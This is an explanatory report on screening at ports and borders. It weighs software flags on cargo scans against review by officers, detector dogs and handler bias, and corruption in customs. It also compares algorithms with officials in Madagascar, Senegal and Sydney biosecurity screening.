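If every flag at the invented port forces an opening, officers open 5,085 of the 100,000 containers and find 90 loads. Suppose instead that officers check each flagged scan and dismiss 90 per cent of the false flags but also 20 per cent of the true ones. They then open about 572 containers and find 72 loads. Their review avoids about 4,500 openings but misses 18 loads that the software flagged, or one load for every 251 openings avoided.

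Forced opening is therefore the better design if missing a load does more harm than about 251 openings. If an opening cost 1,000 euros in labour and delay, the dividing line would be a load whose escape did about 251,000 euros' worth of harm. (This leaves out the cost of reading the flagged scans, which is small next to that of unloading containers.)

The dividing line depends on the officers' skill. If officers dismiss a share d of false flags and a share s of true ones, and v is the positive predictive value, they avoid 1 + (d/s)(1 − v)/v openings per lost load. Officers who dismissed flags at random would have d equal to s and would avoid only about 56 openings per lost load. The table also shows what the dismissal rates from the 2022 airport experiment would mean at the port.

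| How officers treat flags | Containers opened | Loads found | Openings avoided per lost load | Loads found by stricter software with as many openings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open every flagged container | 5,085 | 90 | – | – |
| Dismiss 90% of false and 20% of true flags | 572 | 72 | 251 | 64 |
| Dismiss 87% and 42%, as with devices in trays | 702 | 52 | 116 | 67 |
| Dismiss 92% and 54%, as with devices in bags | 441 | 41 | 96 | 60 |

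The last column is for a port that avoids openings by making the software stricter instead of having officers review its flags. The software then flags only the most suspicious scans, and the port opens every container it still flags. These figures assume that suspicion scores for innocent and loaded containers follow two overlapping normal curves, as in the earlier calculation of a reader's cut-off. The skilled officers in the second row find 8 more loads than the stricter software, but officers with the airport screeners' dismissal rates find 15 to 19 fewer. A port with officers like these would do better to change the software's threshold than to have them filter its flags.

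Cargo officers may well be more skilled than that comparison suggests, since they can consult papers. But only 1.8 per cent of the port's flags are correct, compared with 26 per cent in the airport experiment, and officers who almost never see a flag confirmed may dismiss more of the true ones. A port can measure both shares by inserting artificial contraband into scans and opening a random sample of the containers that officers dismiss.

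Limited capacity strengthens the case for review. Suppose the port can open only 1,000 containers in the period. If it chose them at random from the 5,085 flagged, it would find about 18 loads. If the skilled officers reviewed the flagged containers first, it would find 72 and could still open more than 400 others. Stricter software would again be a serious alternative, since the port could open the 1,000 containers with the highest scores. A rule that every flagged container must be opened is safe only if the agency matches the number of flags to the number of containers it can open.

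Different kinds of contraband may also call for different designs. A missed shipment of explosives could easily do more harm than 251 openings, whereas a few undeclared cartons of cigarettes would not. The port could require officers to open any container the software flags for explosives, and let them decide whether to open one flagged for tobacco. It would have to work out the dividing line separately for each kind of contraband, because explosives-detection software has its own false-alarm rate and explosives are probably much rarer than tobacco.

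None of these arrangements would find the 10 loads that the software leaves unflagged. Airport screeners also look for items that the software misses, and both Huegli and colleagues in 2022 and their successors in 2025 advise airports to continue this even if every alarm leads to a search. But in the 2022 experiment, screeners wrongly flagged 3 to 9 per cent of the harmless images on which the software had raised no alarm. At the rates in that experiment, officers who read the port's 94,915 unflagged scans would find between two and four of the 10 loads and open about 2,800 to 8,500 harmless containers, at least 1,500 for each load found.

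A port would need readers who refer far fewer innocent containers. If they referred half a per cent of the innocent unflagged containers, about the rate at which CBP's officers refer scanned cars, the port would open about 475 of them. The readers would have to find at least two of the 10 hidden loads to keep the port below 251 openings per load found. Even one find could be worth more than its cargo if it revealed a hiding place that the port's software does not recognise.

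## Wildlife scanners and detector dogs: when a second check is independent

The airport screeners who judged the software's alarms looked at the same image the software had analysed. An agency can learn more from a second check that uses different evidence. Customs services already have one in detector dogs, which smell the cargo. But a dog's handler may know what the scan showed, and dogs are very good at picking up cues from people.

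### Seahorses in a suitcase

In June 2026 a team led by Vanessa Pirotta of Macquarie University in Sydney published an algorithm to detect shark fins, dried seahorses and sea cucumbers in luggage. It uses three-dimensional X-ray (CT) scans from the type of machine that many airports already use to find explosives. *Finding Nemo*, the journal publisher's account of the study, describes 298 scans. The team wrapped some samples in tin or clothes, hid some in children's toys, and used threat image projection to add some to scans of bags that contained no smuggled goods. Most of the samples were on loan from the Australian Museum and came from seizures, according to Mongabay's *Thinking how traffickers think* (2026). One fin came from a beached bull shark and another from a Sydney grocer.

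| | Samples | Detection rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shark fins | 18 | 95% | 2% |
| Seahorses | 30 | 96% | 9% |
| Sea cucumbers | 20 | 86% | 1% |
| Overall | 68 | 92% | 13% |

Pirotta's own Macquarie University article, *Seahorses and shark fins are illegally trafficked*, gives detection rates that differ by a percentage point or less. Seahorses had the highest detection rate and by far the most false positives, as one would expect if the algorithm reports seahorses on less evidence than sea cucumbers.

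A false alarm rate of 13 per cent is high for an airport, although the publisher describes these results as highly accurate. If that rate held for ordinary luggage, and one bag in 1,000 contained one of the three products, the algorithm would raise about 141 false flags for every correct one. The detection rates may also be overstated. The team tested the algorithm on images that were not used in training, but the 298 scans came from only 68 samples, so many are repeats. Unless the team also kept whole samples out of training, a test image could show a fin that was in the training images in another position.

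### Lizards in the post

An earlier algorithm from Pirotta's team did much worse on real smuggling than in development. It was designed to detect lizards, birds and fish, and in a 2022 study it had a hit rate of 82 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 1.6 per cent. DAFF, Australia's agriculture department, helped to test it. *Detect and Trace* (2026) describes a field trial in Sydney from July 2023 to January 2024. Border officers picked out suspicious parcels in the outgoing mail by their own inspection, and 48 parcels that held wildlife went through the scanner unopened. One version of the algorithm detected 10 of the 48 (21 per cent), and a better version detected 27 (56 per cent).

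The article's main explanation for the misses is that the training images were less cluttered than real parcels, in which smugglers had put animals in socks, printers, toys and cereal packets. Small geckos were also harder to see on the scans than large lizards. One consignment held crayfish, for which the algorithm had no category, so some of the misses were probably unavoidable. The better version had 78 more lizard examples in its training data, which suggests that more training would help further.

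Nobody scanned any innocent parcels, so the trial has no false-alarm rate. It also can't show whether the software would catch parcels that officers miss, because officers had already caught all 48 parcels in the trial. The better algorithm would have missed 21 of them. The article recommends a blind test that includes innocent parcels. Someone outside the project might be best placed to run it, since Pirotta and three co-authors work for Rapiscan, which makes the scanner.

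### Would better software replace the dog?

Discussing the 2026 algorithm, Pirotta said that AI is not "a replacement for human and sniffer dog detection". Several of the reasons in the publisher's account are limits of current technology. CT scanners are expensive, and many airports have only two-dimensional scanners. The algorithm recognises three products, while smugglers trade in many other species. An agency could overcome both limits with money and more training data.

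False alarms are a more lasting reason, because somebody has to check them. Suppose one bag in 1,000 contains wildlife, and a later version keeps its 92 per cent detection rate but cuts its false-alarm rate from 13 per cent to 1 per cent. It would still raise about 11 false flags for every correct one. This is a reason to have staff open flagged bags, but it does not show that people or dogs should also search bags the software does not flag.

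Pirotta's other reason would still apply even if the algorithm were much better. She points out that researchers can only mock up smuggling methods that somebody has already detected. More data of the same kind would not include hiding places that nobody has found. Officers have this problem too, since they learn from past seizures. A dog has it less, because it needs to know the smell of the goods, not where smugglers hide them.

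The best argument for keeping dogs, which is missing from the publisher's account, is that an X-ray scan records nothing about smell, so no algorithm can get that information from it. This supports using a second kind of sensor, but that sensor does not always have to be a dog. *Detect and Trace* mentions that researchers are developing electronic noses to detect wildlife.

### Shape and smell

A scan detects the shape and density of a load, and a dog detects its odour, so they can miss different cargo. A large package, for example, is generally easier to see on a scan than a small one but may be harder for a dog to recognise. In *Case Study*, an evaluation of seven explosives dogs, all seven found a 30-gram training sample, but five failed to alert to 13 kilograms of an explosive unfamiliar to them. When the researchers put out 30 grams of the same unfamiliar explosive, five of the seven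 alerted on the first trial, so the amount as well as the substance seems to have affected whether the dogs recognised it. A dog trained only on small samples may therefore be poorly prepared for a container holding half a tonne of drugs.

*Improving Explosive Detection Dog Performance in Sealed Parcel Searches* explains that a parcel's materials and contents change both the amount and the smell of the odour that reaches the dog. A cardboard box that barely shows on an X-ray could therefore be a real obstacle for a dog.

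Some methods of concealment could defeat both the scanner and the dog. Cocaine chemically worked into another material can be hard to see on a scan, and it may also smell different from the cocaine the dog trained on. *Canine Olfaction* reviews research in which dogs trained on ammonium nitrate did not reliably recognise it once it was mixed with powdered aluminium, and some did no better than chance. Checking by both sight and smell makes it more likely that one check will catch what the other misses, but an agency would have to test both on the same loads to know how often that happens.

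Dogs also have trouble reaching cargo because ports stack containers high and seal them. Adelaide University's *Sniffer dogs team up with air sampling device to tackle wildlife trafficking* (2026) describes a device that fits on a container's vent and draws air through a filter, which staff then take to the dog. The researchers hid the pelts of five big cat species in containers, some inside cardboard boxes, and one dog judged the filters with almost 98 per cent accuracy. The tests took place under controlled conditions, and trials in working ports are still to come.

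### How much an alert adds to a flag

At the invented port from the first section, 90 of the software's 5,085 flags are correct, or 1.8 per cent. Suppose the port sends a dog to every flagged container. The dog has a hit rate of 90 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, whatever the software found. It alerts to 81 of the 90 containers that hold contraband and about 250 of the 4,995 that don't. A container with both a flag and an alert therefore has about a 24 per cent chance of holding contraband.

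The odds form of Bayes' theorem gives the same result. The odds after an alert equal the odds before it multiplied by h/f, where h is the dog's hit rate and f is its false-alarm rate. The odds before the alert are 90 to 4,995, or about 1 to 55. The dog's ratio is 90/5, or 18, so the odds after the alert are about 1 to 3.

If the handlers know about the flag, and this raises the dog's false-alarm rate on flagged containers to 30 per cent, the ratio falls from 18 to 3.

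| Dog's false-alarm rate | Alerts on flagged containers | Loads among them | Probability of contraband after an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 331 | 81 | 24% |
| 30% | 1,580 | 81 | 5% |

If the port opens every container with an alert, the handlers' knowledge leads to about 1,250 extra openings and no extra finds. Their expectation might also help the dog find more loads, but even if the hit rate rose to 97 per cent, the probability that a container with an alert holds a load would be only 5.5 per cent.

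The calculation depends on *conditional independence*, which means that among containers without contraband, the dog should be no more likely to alert to a flagged one than to an unflagged one, and among containers with contraband, it should be no more likely to miss the ones the software missed. Flags and alerts should still coincide often, since both respond to contraband. An officer who knows only the dog's test results, and multiplies the odds by 18 when the true ratio is 3, will think the container is almost five times as likely to hold contraband as it is.

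The 90 per cent hit rate is reasonable for an experienced dog, if agencies' own numbers are right. According to The Spokesman-Review's *Meet Merla, the beagle who busted air travelers for 100 meat sandwiches*, the US Department of Agriculture says its airport beagles correctly recognise banned materials about 80 per cent of the time after six months to a year of work and 90 per cent after two years. This could mean the share of banned items the dogs find or the share of their alerts that are right. The 30 per cent figure is invented, and the research on handlers suggests the true figure could be higher or lower.

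### Red paper in a church

The best-known evidence that handlers' beliefs affect a search comes from *Handler beliefs affect scent detection dog outcomes* (Lit, Schweitzer and Oberbauer, 2011). In the study, 18 dog-and-handler teams certified to detect drugs, explosives or both searched four rooms in a church, a building unlikely ever to have held either. The researchers told the handlers that each room might contain up to three target scents, and that red paper marked the location of a scent in two of the rooms. None of the rooms contained drugs or explosives, so every alert was false.

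One room had only a red paper marker. Another had a hidden decoy of sausage and tennis balls to interest the dog. A third had a marker where a decoy was hidden, and the fourth had neither. Each team searched each room twice for five minutes (UC Davis Health, 2011), and an observer noted where the handlers said their dogs had alerted.

The 144 searches produced 225 false alerts, and only 21 searches produced none, according to a summary by AviationPros. There were 32 alerts out of a possible 36 in the room with only a marker, 30 in the room with a marker and a decoy, and 17 in the room with only a decoy. Handlers' beliefs therefore affected where alerts occurred more than what the dogs could smell did.

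However, the markers did not significantly change the average number of alerts per room. Searches without any alert were more common in the unmarked rooms, but teams raised plenty of false alerts there too, probably because the researchers had told handlers to expect scents in every room. Since every handler had been given this expectation, the study cannot show how far it raised the false-alarm rate. It shows more clearly that a visible mark drew alerts towards it. A port that tells a handler which corner of a container looked odd on the scan should expect more alerts at that corner.

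The study also cannot show how the handlers' beliefs led to alerts, because the observer recorded only what handlers reported. A handler might have leaned, slowed down or stared at the red paper, and the dog might have responded by sitting. Or the dog might have only sniffed at the paper, and the handler might have called that an alert. The difference matters for choosing a remedy, because a camera and a second observer could catch a handler who calls an alert that never happened, but might miss a slight change in the handler's posture.

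Because there was nothing to find, Lit and colleagues could not measure hit rates, and they cautioned that their results did not mean the teams could not do their job. Many handlers objected more to the deception. An NPR report carried by WSIU describes handlers and trainers who denounced the study and felt the researchers had tricked them. Lit could not get them to cooperate with more research and called the paper "a real career-ender". Testing the effect of a false belief would have been hard without deceiving anyone, but the reaction helps explain why so few such experiments followed.

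In the church, 85 per cent of searches produced an alert. If a port's dogs raised false alerts on the same share of innocent containers, an alert from even a dog that never missed contraband would raise the probability of finding it from 1.8 to only about 2.1 per cent. This is an extreme case, because the rooms in the church were empty and a scientist had described them as full of drugs. But one police officer in the NPR report said that when his department brings out a dog, it gets an alert "about 99 percent of the time" because officers already know what is in the car. Either the officers' suspicions are nearly always right or the dogs are following them. Either way, the alert adds very little to what the officers already believed.

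### A later test with real scents

DeChant, Ford and Hall (2020), in *Effect of Handler Knowledge of the Detection Task on Canine Search*, tested how handlers' knowledge affects a search without lying to them. They had 20 professional and 39 sport teams search three areas. The first two each contained one target scent, and the third contained none. Half of the handlers learned in advance that there were two targets and that one area was empty. The others knew only that they would search three areas.

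Knowing this made no significant difference to false alerts in the empty area, where 40 per cent of the professional teams and 51 per cent of the sport teams raised one overall. In a further experiment with 53 of the teams, whether the researcher present could see the search or faced a wall also made no significant difference. She knew where the scent was, but she also knew about unintentional cues and had good reason to avoid giving any.

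These results are reassuring about some kinds of knowledge but are weak evidence about the effect of a flag. DeChant and colleagues told handlers how many targets there were, while a flag tells a handler which container is suspicious and often which part of it. Their information may not have changed the handlers' expectations much, since the two groups gave similar answers when asked afterwards whether they had expected a scent in the third area. Professional teams had missed half of the targets in the first area, so some handlers who knew there were two targets had good reason to think one was still ahead of them. With only ten professional teams in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

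The error rates may matter more to a port than the comparison. Professional teams found 50 per cent of the targets in the first area and 65 per cent in the second. A dog with a hit rate of 57.5 per cent, the average of the two, and a false-alarm rate of 40 per cent has a hit-to-false-alarm ratio of only about 1.4. At the invented port, its alert would raise the probability of contraband from 1.8 to about 2.5 per cent. Port dogs may do much better on cargo, since these dogs were searching unfamiliar rooms for a range of substances, but a port cannot assume a ratio of 18 just because its dogs are certified.

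Knowledge did change how sport teams searched. Handlers who knew that one area was empty spent 69 seconds less in the third area than those who didn't. They were right to stop early, but a handler who has heard that a scan was clean might also stop early at a container where the scan missed something. The dog would then be most likely to fail on the loads for which the port needs a second check. A port that counts only false alerts would not notice these misses.

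The videos also give a reason to use skilled handlers. When teams missed a target, the professionals' dogs had still sniffed at its location for 9.5 seconds longer than at a comparable spot nearby, and the sport dogs for 3 seconds longer. The dogs seem to have noticed something without giving a full alert. A handler who recognised this could bring the dog back or open a drawer to release more scent. Handlers quoted in *Insights from the field* also say that dogs' responses can be subtle and that reading them takes experience with the particular dog. But relying on handlers to interpret subtle responses also means that one who expects drugs in a container can mistake an ordinary sniff for an alert.

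### Dogs that rarely find anything

Dogs, like people, do worse when targets are rare. *Calibrating canines* describes how dogs learn that a place or situation, unlike their training sessions, seldom contains a target, and then search less. Psychologists call this *extinction*, the weakening of a behaviour that no longer brings a reward.

*Case Study* shows why an agency should check this explanation before accepting it. Two dogs had failed to alert to the large explosive sample, and the researchers first suspected that the dogs had learned not to expect anything at work. But when they recreated the situation, all seven dogs found the familiar training sample, so they were still searching. Five missed the larger sample because they did not recognise it. The dogs needed training on a wider range of materials and quantities rather than more practice finds.

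Flags could help prevent extinction, in which a dog stops responding to a scent because it is rarely rewarded for finding it. A dog that searched the invented port's containers at random would find contraband about once in every 1,000 searches, while a dog that searched only flagged containers would find it about once in every 56. At 30 searches a day, the first dog would average more than a month between finds and the second about two days. But if a dog is rewarded only where its handler already expects to find something, it might learn to watch the handler.

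Agencies can also hide samples for the dogs to find. Safety rules often forbid planting real explosives in a working airport or port, so *Calibrating canines* proposes a harmless odour that is rare in the environment and that the dog has learned to find. The method resembles threat image projection, except that someone has to collect the samples afterwards. It could keep a dog searching, but a high score on the harmless odour would not show that the dog can recognise cocaine. An agency should also hide some of the samples in unflagged cargo and keep their locations from the handler. Hiding them all in flagged containers would teach both dog and handler that only flagged cargo is worth attention.

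### Searching without knowing about the flag

In a *blind search*, the handler does not know what the earlier check found, and in a double-blind search, nobody else present knows either. According to the NPR report, Fred Helfers, a retired police handler, designed a double-blind certification test for a dog association in the American Northwest. He rolls dice to decide which suitcases or cars will contain drugs, so sometimes several in a row are empty. At one event, some new teams failed such a run. Helfers thought they could not accept that there was nothing to find, and "overworked" the car.

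A certificate from such a test shows that a team can search without guidance, but not that it does so at work. At a port, withholding the scan may not be enough to hide the flag from the handler. If dogs search only vehicles in secondary inspection, as at many US crossings, the handler knows that somebody was suspicious because the vehicle is there. To hide the flag, the port has to mix flagged containers with unflagged ones.

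The port would not need to add many unflagged containers. If it added one at random for each flagged container, the handler could not tell which were flagged, so the flags could not influence which containers drew alerts. Handlers might still raise too many false alerts because they knew that half of the containers were suspicious, but the port would see that in the results for the unflagged half. Adding the unflagged containers would double the number of searches from 5,085 to 10,170. At a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, the additional searches would produce about 254 more alerts, and the port would have to open those containers or knowingly ignore its dogs. Over two such periods, the additional searches would also find about one load that the software had missed.

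Few ports could run blind searches on all their cargo, but a sample would be enough to test whether handlers' knowledge affects their dogs' alerts. If a port made one search in ten blind, and dogs alerted to 6 per cent of flagged containers without contraband in those searches but 20 per cent in the others, the difference would show that handlers' knowledge was causing false alerts. The port would need to record searches that found nothing as carefully as those that led to a seizure. *Cueing and Probable Cause* (Ensminger and Papet, 2011) describes a Florida officer who kept field records of his dog's work only when he made an arrest, so that, as the state's supreme court noted, nobody could tell how often the dog had alerted to a car without contraband.

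Some alerts remain ambiguous even with good records. When a dog alerts but no drugs are found, handlers often attribute the alert to *residual odour*, the smell left by drugs that were once there. They may be right, since smells linger in fabric. But a port deciding whether to unload a container today needs to know whether it holds drugs now, so for that purpose the port should count the alert as false. To judge how well the dog detects odours, the port should keep these cases separate and rely on tests in places that have never held drugs.

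Ports should keep each dog with its usual handler and withhold the scan result from both. Giving the dog to a second handler who has not seen the scan might save time, but *You Are Not My Handler!* suggests that this could do more harm than good. Nine dogs found significantly fewer targets with an unfamiliar handler, and three of them would not work for that person at all.

Adelaide University's air filters could make blind searches much easier. Staff could number the filters, mix in some from unflagged containers, and bring them to the dog in random order. The handler would never see the container, its papers or the lane it was in. The port would still have to collect the air, but it would not need to move a dog around the yard or find unflagged trucks to park beside the flagged one.

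### When handlers should be told

Telling handlers where to search is useful because containers are large and dogs tire. A handler who knows that the floor looked odd can have the dog sniff there. *Detect and Trace* also notes that scans let staff prepare for venomous snakes before they open a parcel, and a handler would want the same warning before the dog sniffs it.

Suppose a dog finds 60 per cent of loads, with a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, when its handler doesn't know where to look, and that telling the handler raises these rates to 90 and 10 per cent. The ratio of the first rate to the second falls from 12 to 9, so each alert is weaker evidence. But the port finds 81 loads instead of 54 and opens about 580 containers instead of 304. That is about ten extra openings for each extra load, which is worthwhile by the standards of the previous section. None of the studies described here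 measured such a gain in the hit rate, so the case for telling handlers is plausible but untested.

Whether to tell the handler about the flag should depend on what the alert is for. If officers have already decided to open the container and need the dog to find the package, the handler should have all the information available. If the alert will decide whether they open it, or will be cited later as separate support for the flag, the handler should not know about the flag. Ensminger and Papet, who otherwise defend the use of dog evidence, point out that a dog cannot independently support a suspicion it got from its handler.

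A port can also do both in order, much as Kunar's participants read a mammogram before they saw the software's marks. The team searches the whole container blind and the handler records the result. A colleague then tells the handler what the scan showed, and the dog searches that spot again. The second search takes only a few minutes and gives the dog another chance to detect a faint smell. Officers can act on an alert from either search, but they should multiply the odds by 18 only for an alert in the first, and only if the dog's blind tests on cargo support that figure.

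## Madagascar, Senegal and passenger biosecurity: comparing officials with algorithms

In the experiments with airport screeners and dog handlers, people dismissed correct flags only by mistake, but an officer at a real border may dismiss one because a smuggler has paid for it. Economists have studied such corruption in customs and tax offices, and some researchers have compared officials' choices with an algorithm's on real cases, with mixed results. Tax inspectors in Senegal chose more productive audits than a risk score did, while a study in Sydney found that statistical profiles would pick out passengers carrying undeclared fruit, meat and similar goods better than officers do.

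### Price advice for customs inspectors in Madagascar

Madagascar's customs service collected nearly half of the country's tax revenue in 2019. In about two-thirds of recorded customs fraud, importers understate the price of their goods. Scanning and unloading do little to reveal this, because a load can be correctly described and counted but falsely priced. Chalendard, Duhaut and colleagues (2020) studied whether telling inspectors what the goods should cost helps them catch more fraud, in *Does Better Information Curb Customs Fraud?*

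GasyNet, a public-private partnership, scores the risk of each declaration and recommends that inspectors check the documents, the cargo or nothing. The customs service's own risk unit adds a second recommendation. The inspector then decides, and may choose a stricter check or, in exceptional cases, a looser one. For about 6 per cent of declarations, specialists abroad also write *valuation advice*, a detailed report on what the goods are probably worth. People write these reports, so the study tests how officials use good information, not whether software can produce it.

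GasyNet tends to advise on the declarations that look most suspicious, so comparing declarations with and without advice would exaggerate the advice's effect. The researchers instead used the fact that GasyNet advised on a larger share of declarations with the same risk score in some ports and months than in others. They assumed that this share affected inspectors' decisions only through the advice.

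Estimated this way, advice raised the share of declarations in which inspectors recorded fraud by 21.7 percentage points; the average share without advice was 3.2 per cent. It also raised taxes by 5.2 per cent and roughly doubled clearance times. Each report cost about $250 and would bring in about $441 in extra tax on an average declaration.

When inspectors received advice on a declaration, they still corrected only about 30 per cent, on average, of the gap between the importer's price and the specialists' price. They corrected less when more money was at stake. When importers had declared about half of the advised value, inspectors raised the declared value by about 22 per cent on ordinary declarations, but by only 10 per cent when the tax due on the advised value exceeded $10,000.

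The study's regression results imply that inspectors recorded fraud more often on high-stakes declarations when the declared value was up to about a quarter below the advised one, and less often when the gap was larger. This would make sense if inspectors corrected small frauds to have something on record and let large ones through. Chalendard and colleagues similarly describe the inspectors' behaviour as box-ticking and attribute the weak response on high-stakes declarations to opportunism.

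The inspectors' incentives make bribery plausible. They earned about $11,000 a year plus a share of the fines they issued, and the best performer at the main port could win a quarterly bonus of $1,000. A very senior civil servant told the researchers that some inspectors received more than $200,000 a year in informal payments. In a survey, only 6 per cent of inspectors said the service punished unethical behaviour.

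Another possible explanation is that some inspectors gave in to threats without taking any money. In the same survey, 31 per cent of inspectors said that traders regularly threatened them. The advised values could also be too high. Because these values determined which declarations counted as high-stakes, an overestimate could both push a declaration into that group and make it look heavily undervalued. An honest inspector would then be right to correct it by less than advised. Some of the high-stakes differences also lose statistical significance after a correction for the number of comparisons.

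### Detailed comments and notices of monitoring

From October 2018 to February 2019, the customs service ran a randomised trial at eight seaports. Each working day, GasyNet randomly selected 24 high-risk declarations, and the service's risk unit had to write detailed comments on at least 18 of them. The comments were supposed to include a suggested price, references to similar past shipments and instructions for the inspector on what to check. Each week, the service also randomly tagged 20 to 25 declarations with a notice that it would later review how the inspector had handled them. The table gives the results for declarations that had no valuation advice.

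| | Average without either | Effect of detailed comments | Effect of monitoring notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspector scanned the cargo | 20.9% | +10.6 points | +9.5 points |
| Inspector recorded fraud | 3.2% | +3.1 points | +0.2 points |
| Increase in tax after inspection | 0.7% | +1.0 point | +0.3 points |

Detailed comments roughly doubled the share of declarations in which inspectors recorded fraud, but brought in little extra tax. The comments cost little because the risk unit hired nobody for the trial. Before the trial, the unit had often left comments blank or copied GasyNet's. Its head then divided the staff into three teams, and they began keeping a database of past frauds.

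Comments that gave a price or weight, or referred to a past shipment, raised recorded fraud by 4.7 percentage points, while vaguer ones had no effect on it. With either kind of comment, the share of declarations that inspectors scanned rose by about 10 percentage points. The risk unit may have written precise comments where fraud was easiest to prove, but the researchers report similar results from a check that used differences between the three teams.

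A risk score without an explanation is like a vague comment, because it gives an officer reason to be suspicious but no indication of what to look for. If customs officers respond to software as these inspectors did to comments, a flag that identifies the mismatch, such as a declared weight that is too low for the density in the scan, would be more useful than a percentage alone. This is an inference, since the trial did not compare such flags.

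Inspectors who received the monitoring notice scanned more, perhaps because a reviewer could easily check this, but they did not record more fraud or collect significantly more tax. However, only 196 declarations in this comparison had a notice, so the result is compatible with anything from a fall of about 2.5 percentage points in recorded fraud to a rise of nearly 3, which would almost match the effect of the comments. Inspectors also had little reason to fear the reviewers, because the notices mentioned no penalty and the trial followed a period of strikes and coincided with elections that led to a change of customs leadership.

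All these results depend on fraud that inspectors themselves recorded. Chalendard and colleagues think extortion of honest importers is unlikely to explain the increase, because undervaluation is so common, but they could not measure extortion directly. A few importers complained that inspectors had used the trial to demand bribes.

### Steering cargo to a chosen inspector

The strongest argument for limiting officers' discretion comes from Madagascar's main port, Toamasina. Official rules required the port to assign import declarations to inspectors at random. Chalendard, Fernandes and colleagues (2023), in *Corruption in Customs*, found that somebody had manipulated the assignments. Declarations not assigned at random carried a higher risk of tax evasion, but inspectors cleared them faster and were less likely to call them fraudulent.

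VoxDev's *Corruption in Customs*, an interview with two of the researchers, describes how they looked for inspectors and customs brokers (the agents who file declarations for importers) who were paired more often than chance would explain. Suppose a port has 16 inspectors and a broker files 160 declarations. Random assignment would give each inspector about 10 of them, with a standard deviation of about 3. If one inspector handled 40, that would be almost ten standard deviations above the average and very unlikely to be chance. An agency can run this test on its own records without knowing what was in any container.

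The scheme cost about 3 per cent of all taxes collected, and a few inspectors and brokers accounted for most of the loss. An earlier draft, *Technology (Ab)use and Corruption in Customs* (2020), estimated that taxes on the suspect declarations would have been 27 per cent higher without the scheme. If both figures are right, these declarations brought in roughly a ninth of all taxes collected.

At the invented port, honest officers who review the software's flags find 72 of the 90 flagged loads. Suppose one of the port's 20 reviewing officers takes bribes to dismiss flags on these loads. If the port assigns scans at random, that officer handles about one load in 20, and the port finds about 68. If smugglers can steer half of their flagged loads to the corrupt officer and the rest are assigned at random, the port finds only about 34.

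Corruption on this scale would strengthen the case for opening every flagged container. Reviewing flags avoids 251 openings for each load it misses when officers are honest, but only about 80 with one corrupt officer and steering. An agency might well accept the first ratio but not the second. It could also protect the assignment of scans, or require a second, randomly chosen officer to approve each dismissal.

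Automation can also move the opportunity for corruption to somebody else. When the Malagasy service handed the assignment of inspectors to a third party, a new kind of manipulation revived the corruption. VoxDev's summary warns that officials can capture IT systems too. At a port that opens every flagged container, a bribed technician who could delete flags from half of the loads would cut the number found from 90 to 45, even if every inspector were honest. The port would need to record who changed a score, a threshold or an assignment, and have somebody outside the technician's team check the record.

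Random assignment has drawbacks where officials are honest. In an experiment in environmental enforcement in Peru, an automated system replaced managers in assigning cases, and the share of cases that staff finished on time fell by 5 percentage points (Ferreira and Cermeño León 2026). Managers had been giving complex cases to experienced analysts, and the automated system stopped this matching. A port could keep some of the benefit of matching by sorting scans by difficulty and assigning the hard ones at random among its experienced readers. Smugglers might then try to influence which scans count as hard, but they could no longer choose a particular officer.

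### Senegal's tax inspectors and a risk score

Senegal's experiment concerned tax audits of firms, not cargo checks. According to *Tax Audits under Weak Fiscal Capacity* (Bachas, 2018), it was motivated by the fact that inspectors who choose their own cases can use information that is not in the files, but may also misjudge firms, be biased or take bribes. Comparing a firm's records from several sources by hand also takes a lot of work, which software could reduce.

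In *Algorithms and Bureaucrats* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2025), inspectors selected half of Senegal's annual audit programme and a transparent risk-scoring algorithm selected the other half. The researchers had newly digitised records, which *Reproducibility package for Algorithms And Bureaucrats* (Brockmeyer, Bachas and colleagues, 2026) lists as tax returns, customs records, payments from the treasury and reports by firms' customers and suppliers. A scoring algorithm can check such records for contradictions, such as a firm reporting lower sales than its customers' purchases imply.

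Inspectors were 17 percentage points less likely to carry out audits selected using the score, and those audits detected 47 per cent less evasion. The audits were also less cost-effective and did not reduce corruption.

The lower completion rate could explain part of the difference in detected evasion. Suppose the 47 per cent compares the two full lists, counting uncompleted audits as finding nothing, and inspectors completed 60 per cent of their own audits and 43 per cent of the score's. If completed audits had been equally productive, the score's list would have yielded 28 per cent less. For the gap to reach 47 per cent, the score's completed audits would also have to find about 26 per cent less on average than the inspectors' own. The 60 per cent is invented, but the example shows how a list of good cases can perform badly when the people who must act on it did not choose them.

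Inspectors may have skipped the cases the score selected because the firms were poor targets or hard to audit. They may also have disliked having their work chosen for them, or protected firms they knew. An abstract for a talk by Brockmeyer reports that the firms' recorded characteristics cannot explain the lower completion rate, so all of these explanations remain possible. In a summary of tax research, the research centre IGC calls implementation the main bottleneck and adds that firms rated the audits selected by the score less positively.

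Bachas and colleagues consider the results consistent with inspectors' expertise, the complexity of the task and the limits of the data. The score was simple, but they estimate that even a machine-learning algorithm would have raised detected evasion only moderately, which suggests that better software alone would not have reversed the result. However, the estimate is limited because past audits reveal evasion only in the firms that inspectors chose to audit.

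The size of the inspectors' advantage is uncertain. According to the abstract of Brockmeyer's talk, the two methods detected similar amounts of evasion, and the score's audits were faster and needed less staff time. Another version of the abstract, by Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, gives the score's shortfall as 89 per cent, and the current version gives 47 per cent. The lower completion rate is the firmer finding because it appears in all three versions. At a port, the equivalent would be officers leaving flagged containers unopened, and an agency could easily count these.

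### Profiling passengers in Sydney

Passenger checks gave the opposite result. Australia screens arriving passengers for undeclared goods that may carry pests or disease, such as fruit and uncooked meat, and officers usually choose whom to screen. *Statistical profiling to predict the biosecurity risk presented by non-compliant international passengers* (Lane, Gao and colleagues, 2018) compared the officers' choices with statistical profiles.

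For about two months in 2015, staff at Sydney airport screened everyone who arrived on one particular flight. Of the 3,361 passengers they recorded, 6.5 per cent had undeclared material. The data therefore included the passengers whom officers would normally have waved through.

The researchers built seven statistical models that used each passenger's age, sex, citizenship group, occupation, reason for the visit and whether they had declared anything. They tested the models by cross-validation, repeatedly fitting each one to nine-tenths of the passengers and predicting the results for the rest. They measured *efficiency*, the share of selected passengers with undeclared material divided by the share among all passengers. Random selection has an efficiency of 1.

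Officers had an efficiency of 1.3, and the models were up to 50 per cent better, which gives a maximum of about 1.95. If staff screened one passenger in ten and the models reached 1.95, the numbers for this flight would be as follows.

| Method | Passengers screened | Passengers found with undeclared material | Passengers missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 336 | 22 | 197 |
| Officers | 336 | 28 | 190 |
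| Best statistical profile | 336 | 43 | 176 |

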